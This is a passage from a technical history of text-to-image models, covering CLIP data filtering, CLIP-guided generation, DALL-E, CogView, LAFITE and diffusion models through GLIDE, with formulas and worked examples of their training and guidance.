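Three million carefully filtered pairs were worth between 6 and 12 million raw ones. Google's filters had discarded far more than three-quarters of the candidates, so the larger, noisier set was better, at least for this purpose. The table also shows diminishing returns. Going from 12 million to 180 million pairs added 17 points on ImageNet, while the next tenfold increase added half a point. Jia and colleagues argued that larger networks make better use of the full set. Their MS-COCO results support this, because a smaller network gained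 almost nothing from the last increase, but on ImageNet the smaller network gained slightly more than the larger one.

In 2023, *Demystifying CLIP Data* introduced MetaCLIP, an attempt to reconstruct OpenAI's method of selecting image-caption pairs. According to the paper, OpenAI had given "very limited information" about its data, and others were imitating the collection by filtering web images with CLIP itself. MetaCLIP instead starts from Common Crawl and a rebuilt list of queries, and limits the number of pairs per query so that no subject dominates. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of data filtering, also distinguishes this approach from collections filtered with the original CLIP.

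With 400 million pairs chosen this way, a mid-sized version of CLIP reached 70.8 per cent on ImageNet, against 68.3 per cent when trained on OpenAI's own pairs. With a billion pairs and the same training budget, it reached 72.4 per cent. The MetaCLIP researchers believed that data was the main reason for CLIP's success, ahead of its architecture and its loss. Their results show that a collection as good as OpenAI's could be built from Common Crawl. They give little evidence about the loss, because every model in the comparison used the same one, though OpenAI had found a fourfold difference when it changed the training task.

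Balancing the subjects means discarding pairs, which hurts the model when pairs are scarce. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Pre-training with Image-text Pair Pruning Based on Word Frequency* (2024) tested MetaCLIP's method on Conceptual Captions. Training on a balanced half of the set gave 12.9 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 11.5 per cent for an unbalanced half and 17.4 per cent for the whole set. OpenAI could discard surplus pictures of common things because the web had so many. Pairs were still plentiful years later, when *Sparse CLIP* (2026) drew its training data from a MetaCLIP collection of about 2.2 billion.

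### Steering a generator with CLIP

CLIP can score how well an image matches a text, which made it useful in image generation. OpenAI used it to rank DALL-E's pictures, LAION used it to filter web data, and Stable Diffusion later used its text encoder. The first use outside OpenAI was CLIP guidance, in which a program searches for an image that CLIP scores as a good match for a given text.

The search needs a network that turns a list of numbers into an image, such as the generator of a GAN or the decoder of an autoencoder. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, described how to find better numbers:

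1. CLIP's text encoder computes the embedding of the user's description, or prompt.
2. The generator turns its current list of numbers, which is random at first, into an image.
3. The program makes many altered copies of the image. It crops them at random, flips or tilts some, shifts the colours and adds noise.
4. CLIP's image encoder computes an embedding for each copy. The loss is the average distance between these embeddings and that of the prompt.
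5. The program works backwards through CLIP and the generator to find out how each number in the list affects the loss, and changes them all slightly to lower it.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, in their experiments 400 times.

This process uses the same arithmetic as training, but it changes the image instead of the parameters of the two networks.

The altered copies are necessary because the corrections from a single image are erratic. A dog remains a dog when a program flips the picture or adds some noise, so an average over many copies gives a steadier direction. Crowson and colleagues found that tilting the copies made the perspective more consistent and that adding noise separated the foreground better from the background. They also dealt with patches of unwanted texture by adding a second term to the loss:

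Loss = CLIP loss + α × (1/N) × sum of zᵢ²

Here z₁ to z_N are the numbers the generator receives, and α sets the weight of the new term. The term pushes these numbers towards zero unless they help to match the prompt. Without such measures, this kind of search can produce an image that scores well but looks like a mess. Tao and colleagues had warned of the same weakness in other fixed networks used to judge GANs.

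Google's DeepDream had used the same loop in 2015 to change a picture until an image classifier recognised a chosen category in it. Crowson and colleagues called the resemblance surprising. DeepDream could target only categories on the classifier's list, whereas CLIP could score how well an image matched any sentence.

CLIP guidance required no new captioned images because it combined two networks that others had already trained. The generator, which could be an autoencoder trained without any text, had learned what pictures look like. CLIP had learned which pictures go with which words from 400 million image-caption pairs. Captioned images were still as important as before, but OpenAI had already trained CLIP on them and released the model for anyone to download.

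### The notebooks of 2021

Ryan Murdock, who posted online as advadnoun, was the first to publish a working version. He released Deep Daze in January 2021, according to *Painting with words*, a history on the blog of the software company Replicate (jakedahn, 2023). It was a notebook, a web page of code that users could run on Google's computers through its Colab service. Deep Daze combined CLIP with SIREN, a small network that calculates the colour of each pixel from its position. SIREN had no prior training on pictures, so all the guidance came from CLIP. The results were abstract and only faintly resembled the prompt.

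About a week later Murdock published The Big Sleep, which replaced SIREN with BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet. Its scenes were easier to make out but still full of errors. CLIP was the same in both notebooks, so the improvement must have come mostly from BigGAN, which had already learned what photographs look like.

In April 2021 Katherine Crowson released notebooks that combined CLIP with VQGAN, an autoencoder that builds its codes from a fixed list of tokens and uses a GAN's discriminator to keep its images sharp. Murdock had developed a very similar combination at the same time but had not released it. The new images had recognisable brush strokes and pencil marks, and painters' names worked well in prompts. Crowson and colleagues generated pictures in the styles of six artists and submitted them to Google's reverse image search. The closest match each time was a real painting by the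 artist whose style was used.

They also asked people to rate how well images matched twelve prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6. The best version of GLIDE tested, an OpenAI diffusion model from late 2021, averaged 3.3, and minDALL-E, an independent imitation of DALL-E, averaged 2.7. The researchers gave the other models an advantage by picking the best of five images from each, while using the first image from VQGAN-CLIP. But they had also chosen the prompts, based on their experience with such programs, and many were for paintings or drawings, which suited VQGAN-CLIP. OpenAI had refused them access to the full DALL-E and GLIDE, so they could compare VQGAN-CLIP only with much smaller substitutes.

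The method needed only 11 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on the K80 processor that Google lent to Colab users for free. Crowson and colleagues wrote that an image took less than three minutes in a notebook, but they measured more than 15 minutes on a K80. The shorter time probably refers to one of the faster processors that Colab also offered. By the spring of 2022, more than a dozen commercial apps offered the method, and people had used it over 10 million times on such apps.

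Many users were not programmers. If they disliked an image, they changed the wording of the prompt and tried again. Some stopped the program halfway, edited the picture by hand and let it continue. Crowson and colleagues show prompts with phrases such as "trending on artstation", which refers to a website for professional illustrators. Such a phrase steers the search towards pictures that resemble those with similar text in CLIP's training data, even though it describes no object.

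VQGAN-CLIP's main drawback was that it was slow, because it had to start a new search for every image. On a V100, it took 188 seconds per image, while minDALL-E took 16 seconds and the released version of GLIDE took 10. VQGAN-CLIP needed no training beyond what others had already done for CLIP and VQGAN, whereas minDALL-E took 792 V100-hours to train and GLIDE took about 19,200. By these figures, anyone planning to make more than about 16,000 images would have used less compute by training minDALL-E first.

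## How DALL-E drew images from 250 million pairs

OpenAI announced its own text-to-image program, DALL-E, together with CLIP on 5 January 2021. DALL-E learned from captioned images to produce a picture directly from a description, without the slow search that CLIP guidance requires. The blog post *DALL·E* (2021) described the program as a version of GPT-3, an autoregressive transformer that OpenAI had built in 2020 to generate text. DALL-E has 12 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

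DALL-E built on a 2017 method by Aäron van den Oord and colleagues, who trained an autoencoder to turn images into tokens and another network to predict those tokens. OpenAI used a transformer for the prediction, put the caption before the image tokens and trained on a much larger scale.

### From pixels to tokens

A 256 by 256 pixel colour image contains 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. A transformer that predicted them one by one would need far too much memory. Ramesh and colleagues pointed out that it would also use much of its capacity on fine texture and less on the shapes people use to recognise objects.

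OpenAI first trained an autoencoder on the images alone, to shorten the sequence the transformer would have to predict. Its encoder produces a grid of 32 by 32 cells and gives each cell one token from a list of 8,192. The decoder rebuilds the image from these 1,024 tokens. A 256 by 256 image has 196,608 colour values, so the token sequence is only 1/192 as long. The reduction in information is smaller, because a colour value takes up 8 bits and a token 13. The image shrinks from about 1.57 million bits to 13,312, or by a factor of 118. Rebuilt images keep their main features, but a cat's fur, the writing on a shopfront or the thin lines of a drawing may be lost or distorted.

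The encoder is hard to train because choosing a token is an all-or-nothing step. A tiny change to a parameter usually leaves the choice the same, so it doesn't reveal which direction would lower the loss. Ramesh and colleagues therefore gave the decoder a weighted blend of tokens during training instead of a single one. A temperature, as in CLIP's loss, controls how even the blend is. If two tokens have scores of 1.0 and 0.8, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.55 and 0.45, while a temperature of 1/16 gives them 0.96 and 0.04. The full method also adds random noise to the scores. The researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to 1/16 over the first 150,000 updates, which brought the blend close to a single token.

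### Captions and images in one sequence

In DALL-E's training data, each image-caption pair is a sequence of 1,280 tokens. The first 256 are for the caption, whose words and parts of words come from a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens, and padding tokens fill any unused places. The other 1,024 represent the image, row by row from the top left corner. In each of the transformer's 64 layers, an image token can use information from the whole caption but only from some of the earlier image tokens, which reduces computation.

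With p as the probability that the transformer assigns to the correct next token, the loss is

Loss = 1/8 × average of −log p over text tokens + 7/8 × average of −log p over image tokens

If the transformer assigned equal probability to all 8,192 image tokens, the image part of the loss would average −log(1/8,192), or about 9.0. If it assigned the correct token a probability of 5 per cent every time, the average would be about 3.0. Ramesh and colleagues gave the image part more weight because they were mainly interested in generating images, not captions.

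To draw a picture, the program does the following:

1. It converts the description into text tokens.
2. The transformer calculates a probability for each of the 8,192 possible image tokens, and the program picks one at random according to these probabilities.
3. The program adds this token to the sequence and repeats step 2 until it has all 1,024.
4. The decoder turns the tokens into an image.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has 512 images. CLIP scores how well each one matches the description, and the program keeps the best.

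For each finished picture, DALL-E generated 512 candidates of 1,024 image tokens each, or 524,288 tokens in total, and CLIP ranked them. FID on MS-COCO improved clearly as Ramesh and colleagues raised the number of candidates to 32, and more slowly after that. The images that OpenAI published therefore depended partly on CLIP's 400 million training pairs, as well as on DALL-E's own data.

### Data and training compute

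Ramesh and colleagues collected 250 million image-caption pairs from the internet, including Conceptual Captions, pairs from Wikipedia and a filtered part of YFCC100M. They applied some of the filters Google had developed for Conceptual Captions, which removed captions that were very short, not in English or mostly stock phrases such as "photographed on" followed by a date. They also removed images more than twice as long in one direction as in the other, because square crops would probably cut off objects mentioned in the caption.

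OpenAI did not name the other sources. Even if all of YFCC100M had passed the filters and Wikipedia had supplied as many pairs as Google found there, more than 100 million pairs would have come from elsewhere on the web.

The transformer trained on 1,024 V100 processors for 430,000 updates, each using a batch of 1,024 pairs. It processed about 440 million examples in total, which is only 1.76 passes through the data, compared with CLIP's 32. Ramesh and colleagues held back about 606,000 images and found no sign that the transformer did better on its training images than on these. They also considered it small for the amount of data it had. A larger network or a longer run would probably have helped more than additional pairs of the same kind.

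Papers often don't report training compute directly, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research institute's database of AI models. A common rule of thumb is 6 operations per parameter and token, 2 for the prediction and 4 for working out the corrections. DALL-E's 440 million examples contain about 564 billion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × 12 billion × 564 billion ≈ 4 × 10²² FLOP

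This estimate leaves out the autoencoder, which trained separately on 64 V100s, and some of the arithmetic for attention. If the 1,024 processors ran at a third of their top speed, which is a guess, the transformer took about 11 days to train, or 31 processor-years. OpenAI had used 29 processor-years to train the largest ResNet version of CLIP, so the two projects probably used similar amounts of computing.

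### Training with 16-bit numbers

Ramesh and colleagues wrote that the most challenging part of the project was getting models with more than a billion parameters to train with 16-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of the usual 32-bit ones. Even at 16 bits, the model's 12 billion parameters fill 24 gigabytes. Each of their V100 processors had only 16 gigabytes, so they had to divide the parameters among the eight processors in each machine.

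A 16-bit number can't be very small. The smallest positive value in the standard format is about 0.00000006. If a correction during training is 0.00000002, the computer rounds it to zero and that part of the network learns nothing from it. The usual remedy is to multiply all corrections by a large factor and divide by it later. With a factor of 10,000, the correction becomes 0.0002, which the format can hold.

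One factor for the whole network was enough for language models of the same size, but DALL-E's corrections differed too much between layers. A factor large enough for the smallest corrections would have pushed the largest ones beyond the upper limit, so Ramesh and colleagues gave each of the network's 128 blocks its own factor and adjusted it throughout training. They also compressed the corrections sent between machines by about 86 per cent, because the connections were slow.

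### Strengths and weaknesses

OpenAI compared DALL-E with DF-GAN on 1,000 captions from MS-COCO. Five paid online workers judged each pair of images, and the majority decided. They chose DALL-E's image as more realistic in 90.0 per cent of pairs and as the better match for the caption in 93.3 per cent. The result is more impressive because DF-GAN had trained on MS-COCO and DALL-E had not. But CLIP had chosen each of DALL-E's images from 512 candidates, so the vote measured the two OpenAI models together.

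DALL-E did less well on FID. It led on MS-COCO only when the images were slightly blurred, which hides the fine detail that its autoencoder reproduces badly. Without blurring, it scored about 8 points worse than the later, revised version of DF-GAN. About 21 per cent of the MS-COCO test images were also in DALL-E's training data, without their MS-COCO captions, because both collections drew on Flickr. Removing these images hardly changed the score.

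DALL-E's FID was nearly 40 points worse than that of the best earlier system on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The GANs in that comparison had trained only on birds. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that a general model was at a disadvantage on such a specialised collection. They suggested training DALL-E further on it but did not try this.

The pictures that attracted most attention were of things that don't exist, which neither dataset tested. DALL-E could draw a tapir made out of an accordion or an armchair in the shape of an avocado. When asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put sweaters on both animals or drew a hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog. OpenAI reported that DALL-E often mixed up colours when a description contained several objects, and that rewording a description without changing its meaning could make every image wrong.

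DALL-E generates image tokens from top to bottom, so it could also complete a picture from its upper part. When the researchers supplied a photo of a cat as the top half and asked for the same cat as a sketch below, it drew a similar cat. Nobody had trained it to do this, and researchers had previously built special networks for the task.

Ramesh and colleagues took these results as evidence that larger datasets and models could bring further progress. That is plausible, but DALL-E differed from DF-GAN in design as well as scale, with about 3,000 times as many training images and 600 times as many parameters. Their preliminary models, with up to 1.2 billion parameters, had trained on the 3.3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions, but they then enlarged the network along with the dataset. To measure the effect of the data, they would have had to train the same network on both datasets.

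### CogView and LAFITE

Two other projects from 2021 reached similar scores on MS-COCO with far fewer captioned images of their own. For *CogView*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) at Tsinghua University, Alibaba and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence independently developed almost the same method as DALL-E. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 30 million pairs with Chinese text. The largest share came from professional image websites, where pictures usually have captions. About half of the text was originally in English, and they machine-translated it.

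Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *LAFITE*, returned to GANs. They fed CLIP's embedding of the caption into every layer of StyleGAN2, an NVIDIA generator. They also used CLIP's image encoder in the loss to check whether the generated image matched the caption. CLIP's parameters stayed fixed, so only 75 million parameters needed training, 0.6 per cent of DALL-E's total and 1.9 per cent of CogView's.

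| | DALL-E | CogView | LAFITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters trained | 12 billion | 4 billion | 75 million |
| Image-caption pairs | 250 million | 30 million | 3.3 million |
| Use of CLIP | ranks the images | none | text encoder and part of the loss |
| V100 processors | 1,024 | 512 | 4 |
| FID, MS-COCO | 27.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 |
| FID, slightly blurred (radius 1) | 28.0 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| FID, heavily blurred (radius 8) | 85.0 | 23.6 | 14.8 |

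The unblurred scores are too close to rank the systems, especially since Ding and colleagues had to read DALL-E's off a chart. The differences after blurring are much larger, but Ding and colleagues had increased the contrast of CogView's images by a factor of 1.5. This may account for part of CogView's lead over DALL-E, since a heavy blur removes most information except colour and brightness.

By the same rule of thumb, CogView's training took 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, a little over half of DALL-E's total. It ran for 144,000 updates of 6,144 pairs each, or about 29 passes through its data. (Ding and colleagues state that CogView processed 96 billion tokens and DALL-E 56 billion, but the batch sizes in the two papers imply ten times as many for both.) Ding and colleagues could only guess why CogView did so well with an eighth of the pairs. They suggested, among other things, its longer training and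 the cartoons and computer-generated images in DALL-E's data, which look unlike the photographs in MS-COCO. If the second explanation is right, some of DALL-E's additional data made it more versatile but worsened its score.

Ding and colleagues had also struggled to train with 16-bit numbers. An ordinary transformer of CogView's size broke down within 1,000 updates, mainly because values in its deeper layers grew too large. They added steps that kept the values in range, which was simpler than OpenAI's solution. In small experiments, they found that without the caption part of the loss, the images had nothing to do with the text.

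CogView chose the best of 60 images itself instead of relying on CLIP. After further training with the image placed before the caption, it could estimate how probable the caption was given each image. In a test with 50 captions, people chose CogView's picture as the best 37 per cent of the time. They chose a real photograph, compressed and rebuilt by CogView's autoencoder, 60 per cent of the time, which left about 3 per cent for AttnGAN, DM-GAN and DF-GAN combined. DM-GAN came last in these ratings, although its FID on unblurred images was slightly better than CogView's.

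LAFITE still depended on a large dataset and budget indirectly, through CLIP, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledged had already learned from 400 million pairs. When they trained the GAN on MS-COCO with a text encoder that had learned only from text, its FID was 29.55. CLIP's text encoder lowered this to 16.21, and using CLIP's image encoder in the loss as well lowered it to 8.62. The generator and the captioned images were the same each time, so the improvement of about 21 points came from CLIP. This is some of the clearest evidence from 2021 that web captions improved image generation, although CLIP's training method and compute also contributed.

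CLIP could even replace the captions in the GAN's training data. Since CLIP gives an image and its caption similar embeddings, Zhou and colleagues took the embedding of each MS-COCO image, added random noise and used the result in place of a caption's embedding. A GAN trained this way, without any MS-COCO captions, reached an FID of 18.04. The best FID with captions from an image captioning program was 47.21.

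### DALL-E mini

OpenAI published the code for DALL-E's autoencoder but not the trained transformer, so outsiders built their own versions. The best known was DALL-E mini, which anyone could use on the website of the AI company Hugging Face. It became popular for its humorous images in mid-2022, and that June its developers renamed it Craiyon at OpenAI's request. DALL-E mini is a different program from minDALL-E, which Crowson and colleagues had compared with VQGAN-CLIP.

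They also trained a larger version, DALL-E Mega. Weights & Biases' *DALL·E Mega Training Journal* records that it trained on more than 1.8 billion examples, including repeats, about four times as many as DALL-E. After 800 million examples the developers switched to full-precision numbers, which slowed training by only 20 per cent. By then OpenAI had replaced image tokens with diffusion, starting with GLIDE in late 2021, while Google still used tokens for Parti in 2022.

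## Diffusion models and guidance by text, 2015 to 2021

DALL-E draws a picture one token at a time, while a diffusion model works on the whole picture at once. It starts with an image of random noise and removes a little of the noise at a time until a picture is left. Researchers published the idea in 2015, but the first strong images came in 2020, from models that could not take written descriptions. In 2021 researchers found ways to steer diffusion with text, using techniques known as guidance. That December OpenAI combined diffusion and guidance in a program called GLIDE. People clearly preferred its images to DALL-E's, although both programs had learned from the same image-caption pairs.

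### Adding noise and removing it

Gallon, Jentzen and von Wurstemberger (2024), in *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence*, describe diffusion as two processes that run in opposite directions. The forward process adds noise to a training image in steps until only noise is left. The backward process starts with noise and removes it step by step. Adding noise is simple arithmetic, but removing it requires a neural network trained to model what pictures usually look like.

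The most influential version comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They first convert each colour value from the usual scale of 0 to 255 to a scale of −1 to 1. Step t of the forward process is then

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) × xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ × noise

The noise is a fresh random number for each value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The small number βₜ sets the amount of noise. Ho and colleagues raised βₜ evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. The factor in front of xₜ₋₁ shrinks the old value slightly, so the numbers don't grow as noise accumulates.

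Many small doses of this noise add up to one larger dose of the same kind, so the computer can jump straight to any step:

xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × ε

In this formula x₀ is the original value, ε is a single random number from the same bell curve, and aₜ is the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to t. As t increases, aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. By step 1,000 the factor multiplying x₀ is below 0.01.

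Training repeats four steps:

1. The computer picks a training image and a step t at random.
2. It mixes the image with noise according to the second formula.
3. The network receives the noisy image and the number t, and predicts the noise.
4. The computer adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss.

The loss is the squared error of the prediction:

Loss = average of (ε − predicted ε)²

For example, a single value of 191 becomes about 0.5 on the new scale. At step 207, aₜ is about 0.64, so the two factors are 0.8 and 0.6. If the random number is 1, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network, which also receives the surrounding pixels, predicts noise of 0.9, the squared error is 0.01. Removing the predicted noise gives an estimate of the original value: (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.575.

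A program could stop there and use the estimate as the finished picture. But a very noisy image could have come from many different pictures, and a network that minimises squared error predicts something close to their average, which looks blurred. The program therefore removes only a small part of the predicted noise, adds a little new noise and asks the network again:

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − aₜ) × predicted ε) / √(1 − βₜ) + √βₜ × new noise

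At step 207, βₜ is about 0.0042. The program removes 0.0042/0.6 × 0.9 = 0.0063, and the division brings the value to 0.996. If the new random number is −0.5, the program adds 0.065 × (−0.5), or about −0.032, and gets 0.963. It then continues with step 206.

The new noise is larger than the correction. *Text-to-Image*, an online explainer by a programmer, reports the same unexpected pattern in a home-made diffusion model. The method works because the corrections push in a fairly consistent direction over hundreds of steps, while the added noise partly cancels out and later steps remove the rest. The last step adds no noise.

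Ho and colleagues found that the large features of a picture appear first and the details last. In one test with faces, they ran the backward process part of the way, then continued it from that point several times with different random numbers. The faces had little in common if the runs split at the very start, but later splits produced faces that shared features such as hair colour, pose and expression, even though the image at the split could look like pure noise.

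### Why strong images took five years

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, took the idea for diffusion models from the physics of systems that gradually lose their structure. They relied on a 1949 mathematical result that if each forward step adds only a little noise, the reverse of that step also follows a bell curve. The network only has to estimate the curve's mean and spread, which is much easier than describing all possible images at once.

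They tested the method on handwritten digits, tree bark, artificial pictures of overlapping circles, and CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs 32 pixels wide. Their main measure was log likelihood, which is high if a model assigns a high probability to real images it wasn't trained on. On the digits their model scored 317 bits, just behind a GAN with 325. On the circles it beat the previous best method. It could also fill a hole of 100 by 100 pixels in a photo of bark with plausible texture. But in 2020 Ho and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown that diffusion models could generate high-quality images.

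Neither paper explains the delay. Both groups used CIFAR-10, so a lack of data did not cause it. A lack of computing power probably wasn't the main cause either. Ho and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model in 10.6 hours on hardware that they considered similar to eight V100s, or about three and a half days on one V100. On processors ten times slower, the training would have taken about five processor-weeks, less than half of what Joulin and colleagues used for a network at Facebook in 2015.

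The loss made a large difference. In theory, the network should predict the mean of the slightly less noisy image, and the formula for the likelihood gives each step t its own weight. Ho and colleagues had the network predict the noise instead and dropped the weights. They tested the two changes separately on CIFAR-10:

| The network predicts | Loss | FID |
|---|---|---|
| the mean of the less noisy image | weights from theory | 13.22 |
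| the mean of the less noisy image | no weights | training unstable |
| the noise | weights from theory | 13.51 |
| the noise | no weights | 3.17 |

Predicting the noise did not improve results by itself, but together with the simpler loss it cut FID by more than three-quarters. The theoretical weights heavily emphasized images with very little noise. The simpler loss dropped these weights, which shifted training toward noisier images, where the task is harder.

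Tuning diffusion models for likelihood, as was natural after the 2015 paper, may have hidden this improvement. The weighted loss gave a slightly better likelihood than the unweighted loss but much worse images. More than half of the information counted in the likelihood described details too fine for people to see.

The networks had also improved, and some of their parts hadn't existed when Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues ran their experiments. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, a design introduced in 2015 for medical images, which shrinks an image in stages, enlarges it again and carries details across through shortcuts. They added attention from the transformer and a technique from 2018 for keeping the numbers inside the network in a suitable range.

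Researchers made some progress during those five years. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, starting from a different theory, trained a network to remove several levels of noise and reached an FID of 25.32 on CIFAR-10. Ho and colleagues showed that their method was mathematically equivalent to this one. Still, most researchers had less reason to look for alternatives while GANs produced the best pictures.

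The largest model from Ho and colleagues scored an FID of 4.90 on bedroom photographs 256 pixels wide. A GAN from 2017 had scored 8.34, but NVIDIA's StyleGAN had reached 2.65 in 2018. Diffusion was now competitive with GANs, though only on small images or on collections with a single subject.

### Faster drawing and better scores than GANs

A GAN runs its generator once to produce an image, whereas the diffusion model needed 1,000 runs. Ho and colleagues took 300 seconds to generate 128 images at 256 by 256 pixels. In *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020), researchers at Stanford University made generation 10 to 50 times faster without changing the training. Their method estimates the finished image and mixes it with the right amount of predicted noise for a much earlier step. In the example above, the program could go straight from step 207 to step 141, where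 the two factors are about 0.9 and 0.44. The value would be 0.9 × 0.575 + 0.44 × 0.9, or about 0.91. This version of the method adds no new noise, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture.

Ho and colleagues had used a fixed spread for the bell curve at each step. Alex Nichol and Prafulla Dhariwal of OpenAI let the network learn the spread instead. They reported in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) that this cut the number of network runs needed to generate an image to about a tenth, with hardly any loss of quality.

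A few months later, Dhariwal and Nichol turned to ImageNet, whose thousand categories are much harder to generate than bedrooms. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), they suspected that GANs were still ahead because researchers had spent years refining their networks, and because GANs could give up some variety in exchange for better individual pictures.

They dealt with the first by testing changes to the U-Net one at a time. Using attention at several image sizes instead of one helped, as did a component borrowed from BigGAN. Together with a few smaller changes, these lowered FID on ImageNet images of 128 by 128 pixels from 13.21 to 10.21. The data and the number of training steps stayed the same, so the gain came from the design, though with some of the changes each step needed more computation.

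"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" (2021) used classifier guidance to lower FID on ImageNet to 2.97 at 128 by 128 pixels and 4.59 at 256 by 256. Adding a second diffusion model that enlarged smaller images lowered the 256 by 256 score to 3.94. With only 25 runs per image, the paper's main model matched BigGAN-deep, the best GAN on ImageNet, while covering more of the variety in the real photographs. ImageNet has no captions, so none of this progress depended on captions from the web.

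### Guidance with a classifier

Suppose that a diffusion model is to draw a husky. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a separate image classifier on noisy ImageNet images so that it could recognise a husky even halfway through the process. At each step, the program works backwards through the classifier to find out which small change to the pixels would most increase the probability of "husky". This direction is called the gradient. The program shifts the mean for the next step accordingly:

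new mean = old mean + s × variance × gradient of log p(husky | xₜ)

The variance is the squared spread of the bell curve at that step, and the guidance scale s sets the strength of the push. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had derived almost the same formula in an appendix in 2015, as a way to combine a diffusion model with other information about an image.

Guidance multiplies the model's probability for an image by p(husky | image) raised to the power s, the guidance scale. Without guidance, the diffusion model might draw two pictures equally often. If the classifier assigns a 90 per cent probability of husky to the first and 60 per cent to the second, where a tree half hides the dog, then at scale 1 the guided model draws the first 1.5 times as often as the second. At scale 10, it draws the first 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as often.

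As the guidance scale rises, the typical huskies get better and the unusual ones disappear, so the model trades diversity for fidelity. Researchers measure this trade with precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. A higher scale raises precision and lowers recall. BigGAN could make a similar trade by using only less extreme random numbers as input, but when Dhariwal and Nichol tried adding less noise to a diffusion model's steps, the images became blurred.

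High scales were necessary in practice. According to *Text-to-Image*, the classifier gave the requested category a probability of around 50 per cent at scale 1, but people could see that the images didn't match it. At higher scales, the probability rose to nearly 100 per cent and the images did match.

FID and the Inception Score both depend on an image classifier, so Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, asked whether guidance improved these scores partly by producing images that fool classifiers. Dhariwal and Nichol had raised the guidance scale tenfold and reported finding no such images. Guidance was also inconvenient because it required a second network. Researchers had to train a new classifier, since ordinary ones are not trained on noisy images.

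### Guidance with CLIP

Because CLIP can score an image against any description, it could replace the classifier. In 2021 Katherine Crowson, who had already combined CLIP with VQGAN, published a notebook that used CLIP to guide an OpenAI diffusion model trained on ImageNet without captions.

The public version of CLIP had trained on clean images, whereas a diffusion model works mostly with noisy ones. Crowson's program therefore needed altered copies of each image and extra terms in the loss to produce recognisable pictures. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) trained new versions of CLIP on noisy images. They could then steer an ImageNet diffusion model towards a description using only the gradient from one of these versions, and the images were at least as good as those from Crowson's program.

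### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans, who were at Google, removed the second network altogether. They first presented classifier-free guidance at a workshop in 2021. During training, the program sometimes replaces an image's label or caption with a blank. The same network thus learns to predict noise both with and without the caption. When drawing, the program makes both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference:

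guided prediction = prediction without caption + s × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

Suppose that the network predicts noise of 0.2 for a pixel without the caption and 0.3 with it. At scale 3, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 3 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.5. A scale of 0 gives 0.2 and ignores the caption, and a scale of 1 gives the ordinary prediction of 0.3. (Ho and Salimans use a weight w that is 1 less than this scale. With w = 2, their formula gives 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.2, which is also 0.5.)

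If the noisy value is 0.5 at step 207, the corresponding estimates of the original value are 0.475 without the caption, 0.4 with it and 0.25 with guidance. The caption makes the estimated pixel slightly darker, and guidance makes it darker still. Over a whole picture, guidance strengthens the features that distinguish images with this caption from images in general.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Dividing an image's probability given a caption by its probability without one yields a classifier. If both of the model's predictions were exact, the difference between them would be proportional to this classifier's gradient. Real networks aren't exact, and Ho and Salimans pointed out that the guided prediction then need not correspond to any classifier. They saw this as an advantage because the method could not be called an adversarial attack on a classifier, but it also meant the theory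 did not guarantee good results. In their experiments with ImageNet labels, they found much the same trade-off between FID and Inception Score as with classifier guidance.

Classifier-free guidance makes two predictions per step instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation needed to generate an image. But it requires no extra parameters and almost no change to the training code. It also suits text, because classifier guidance would require a classifier that predicts a whole caption from a noisy image.

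### GLIDE

GLIDE stands for Guided Language to Image Diffusion for Generation and Editing. Its main model has 3.5 billion parameters and generates images of 64 by 64 pixels. About 2.3 billion parameters are in an enlarged version of Dhariwal and Nichol's U-Net, and 1.2 billion are in a transformer that encodes the caption. Each attention layer in the U-Net can attend to the embeddings of all the caption's tokens. A second diffusion model, with 1.5 billion parameters, enlarges the image to 256 by 256 pixels and also takes the caption as input.

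After the main training run, Nichol and colleagues trained the model a little longer with 20 per cent of the captions left blank, so that it could use classifier-free guidance. They compared this with guidance by their noise-trained CLIP. People looked at two images for the same MS-COCO caption and chose the more realistic one or the better match. The researchers converted the votes into Elo scores, the system used for ranking chess players:

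| Guidance | Realism | Match with the caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP, scale 2 | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free, scale 3 | 82.7 | 110.9 |

By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 71 per cent of the time for realism and 62 per cent for the match with the caption. But CLIP guidance scored much higher when a separate CLIP model rated the images. Nichol and colleagues concluded that CLIP guidance was probably finding images that suited CLIP's scoring instead of images that fitted the caption better.

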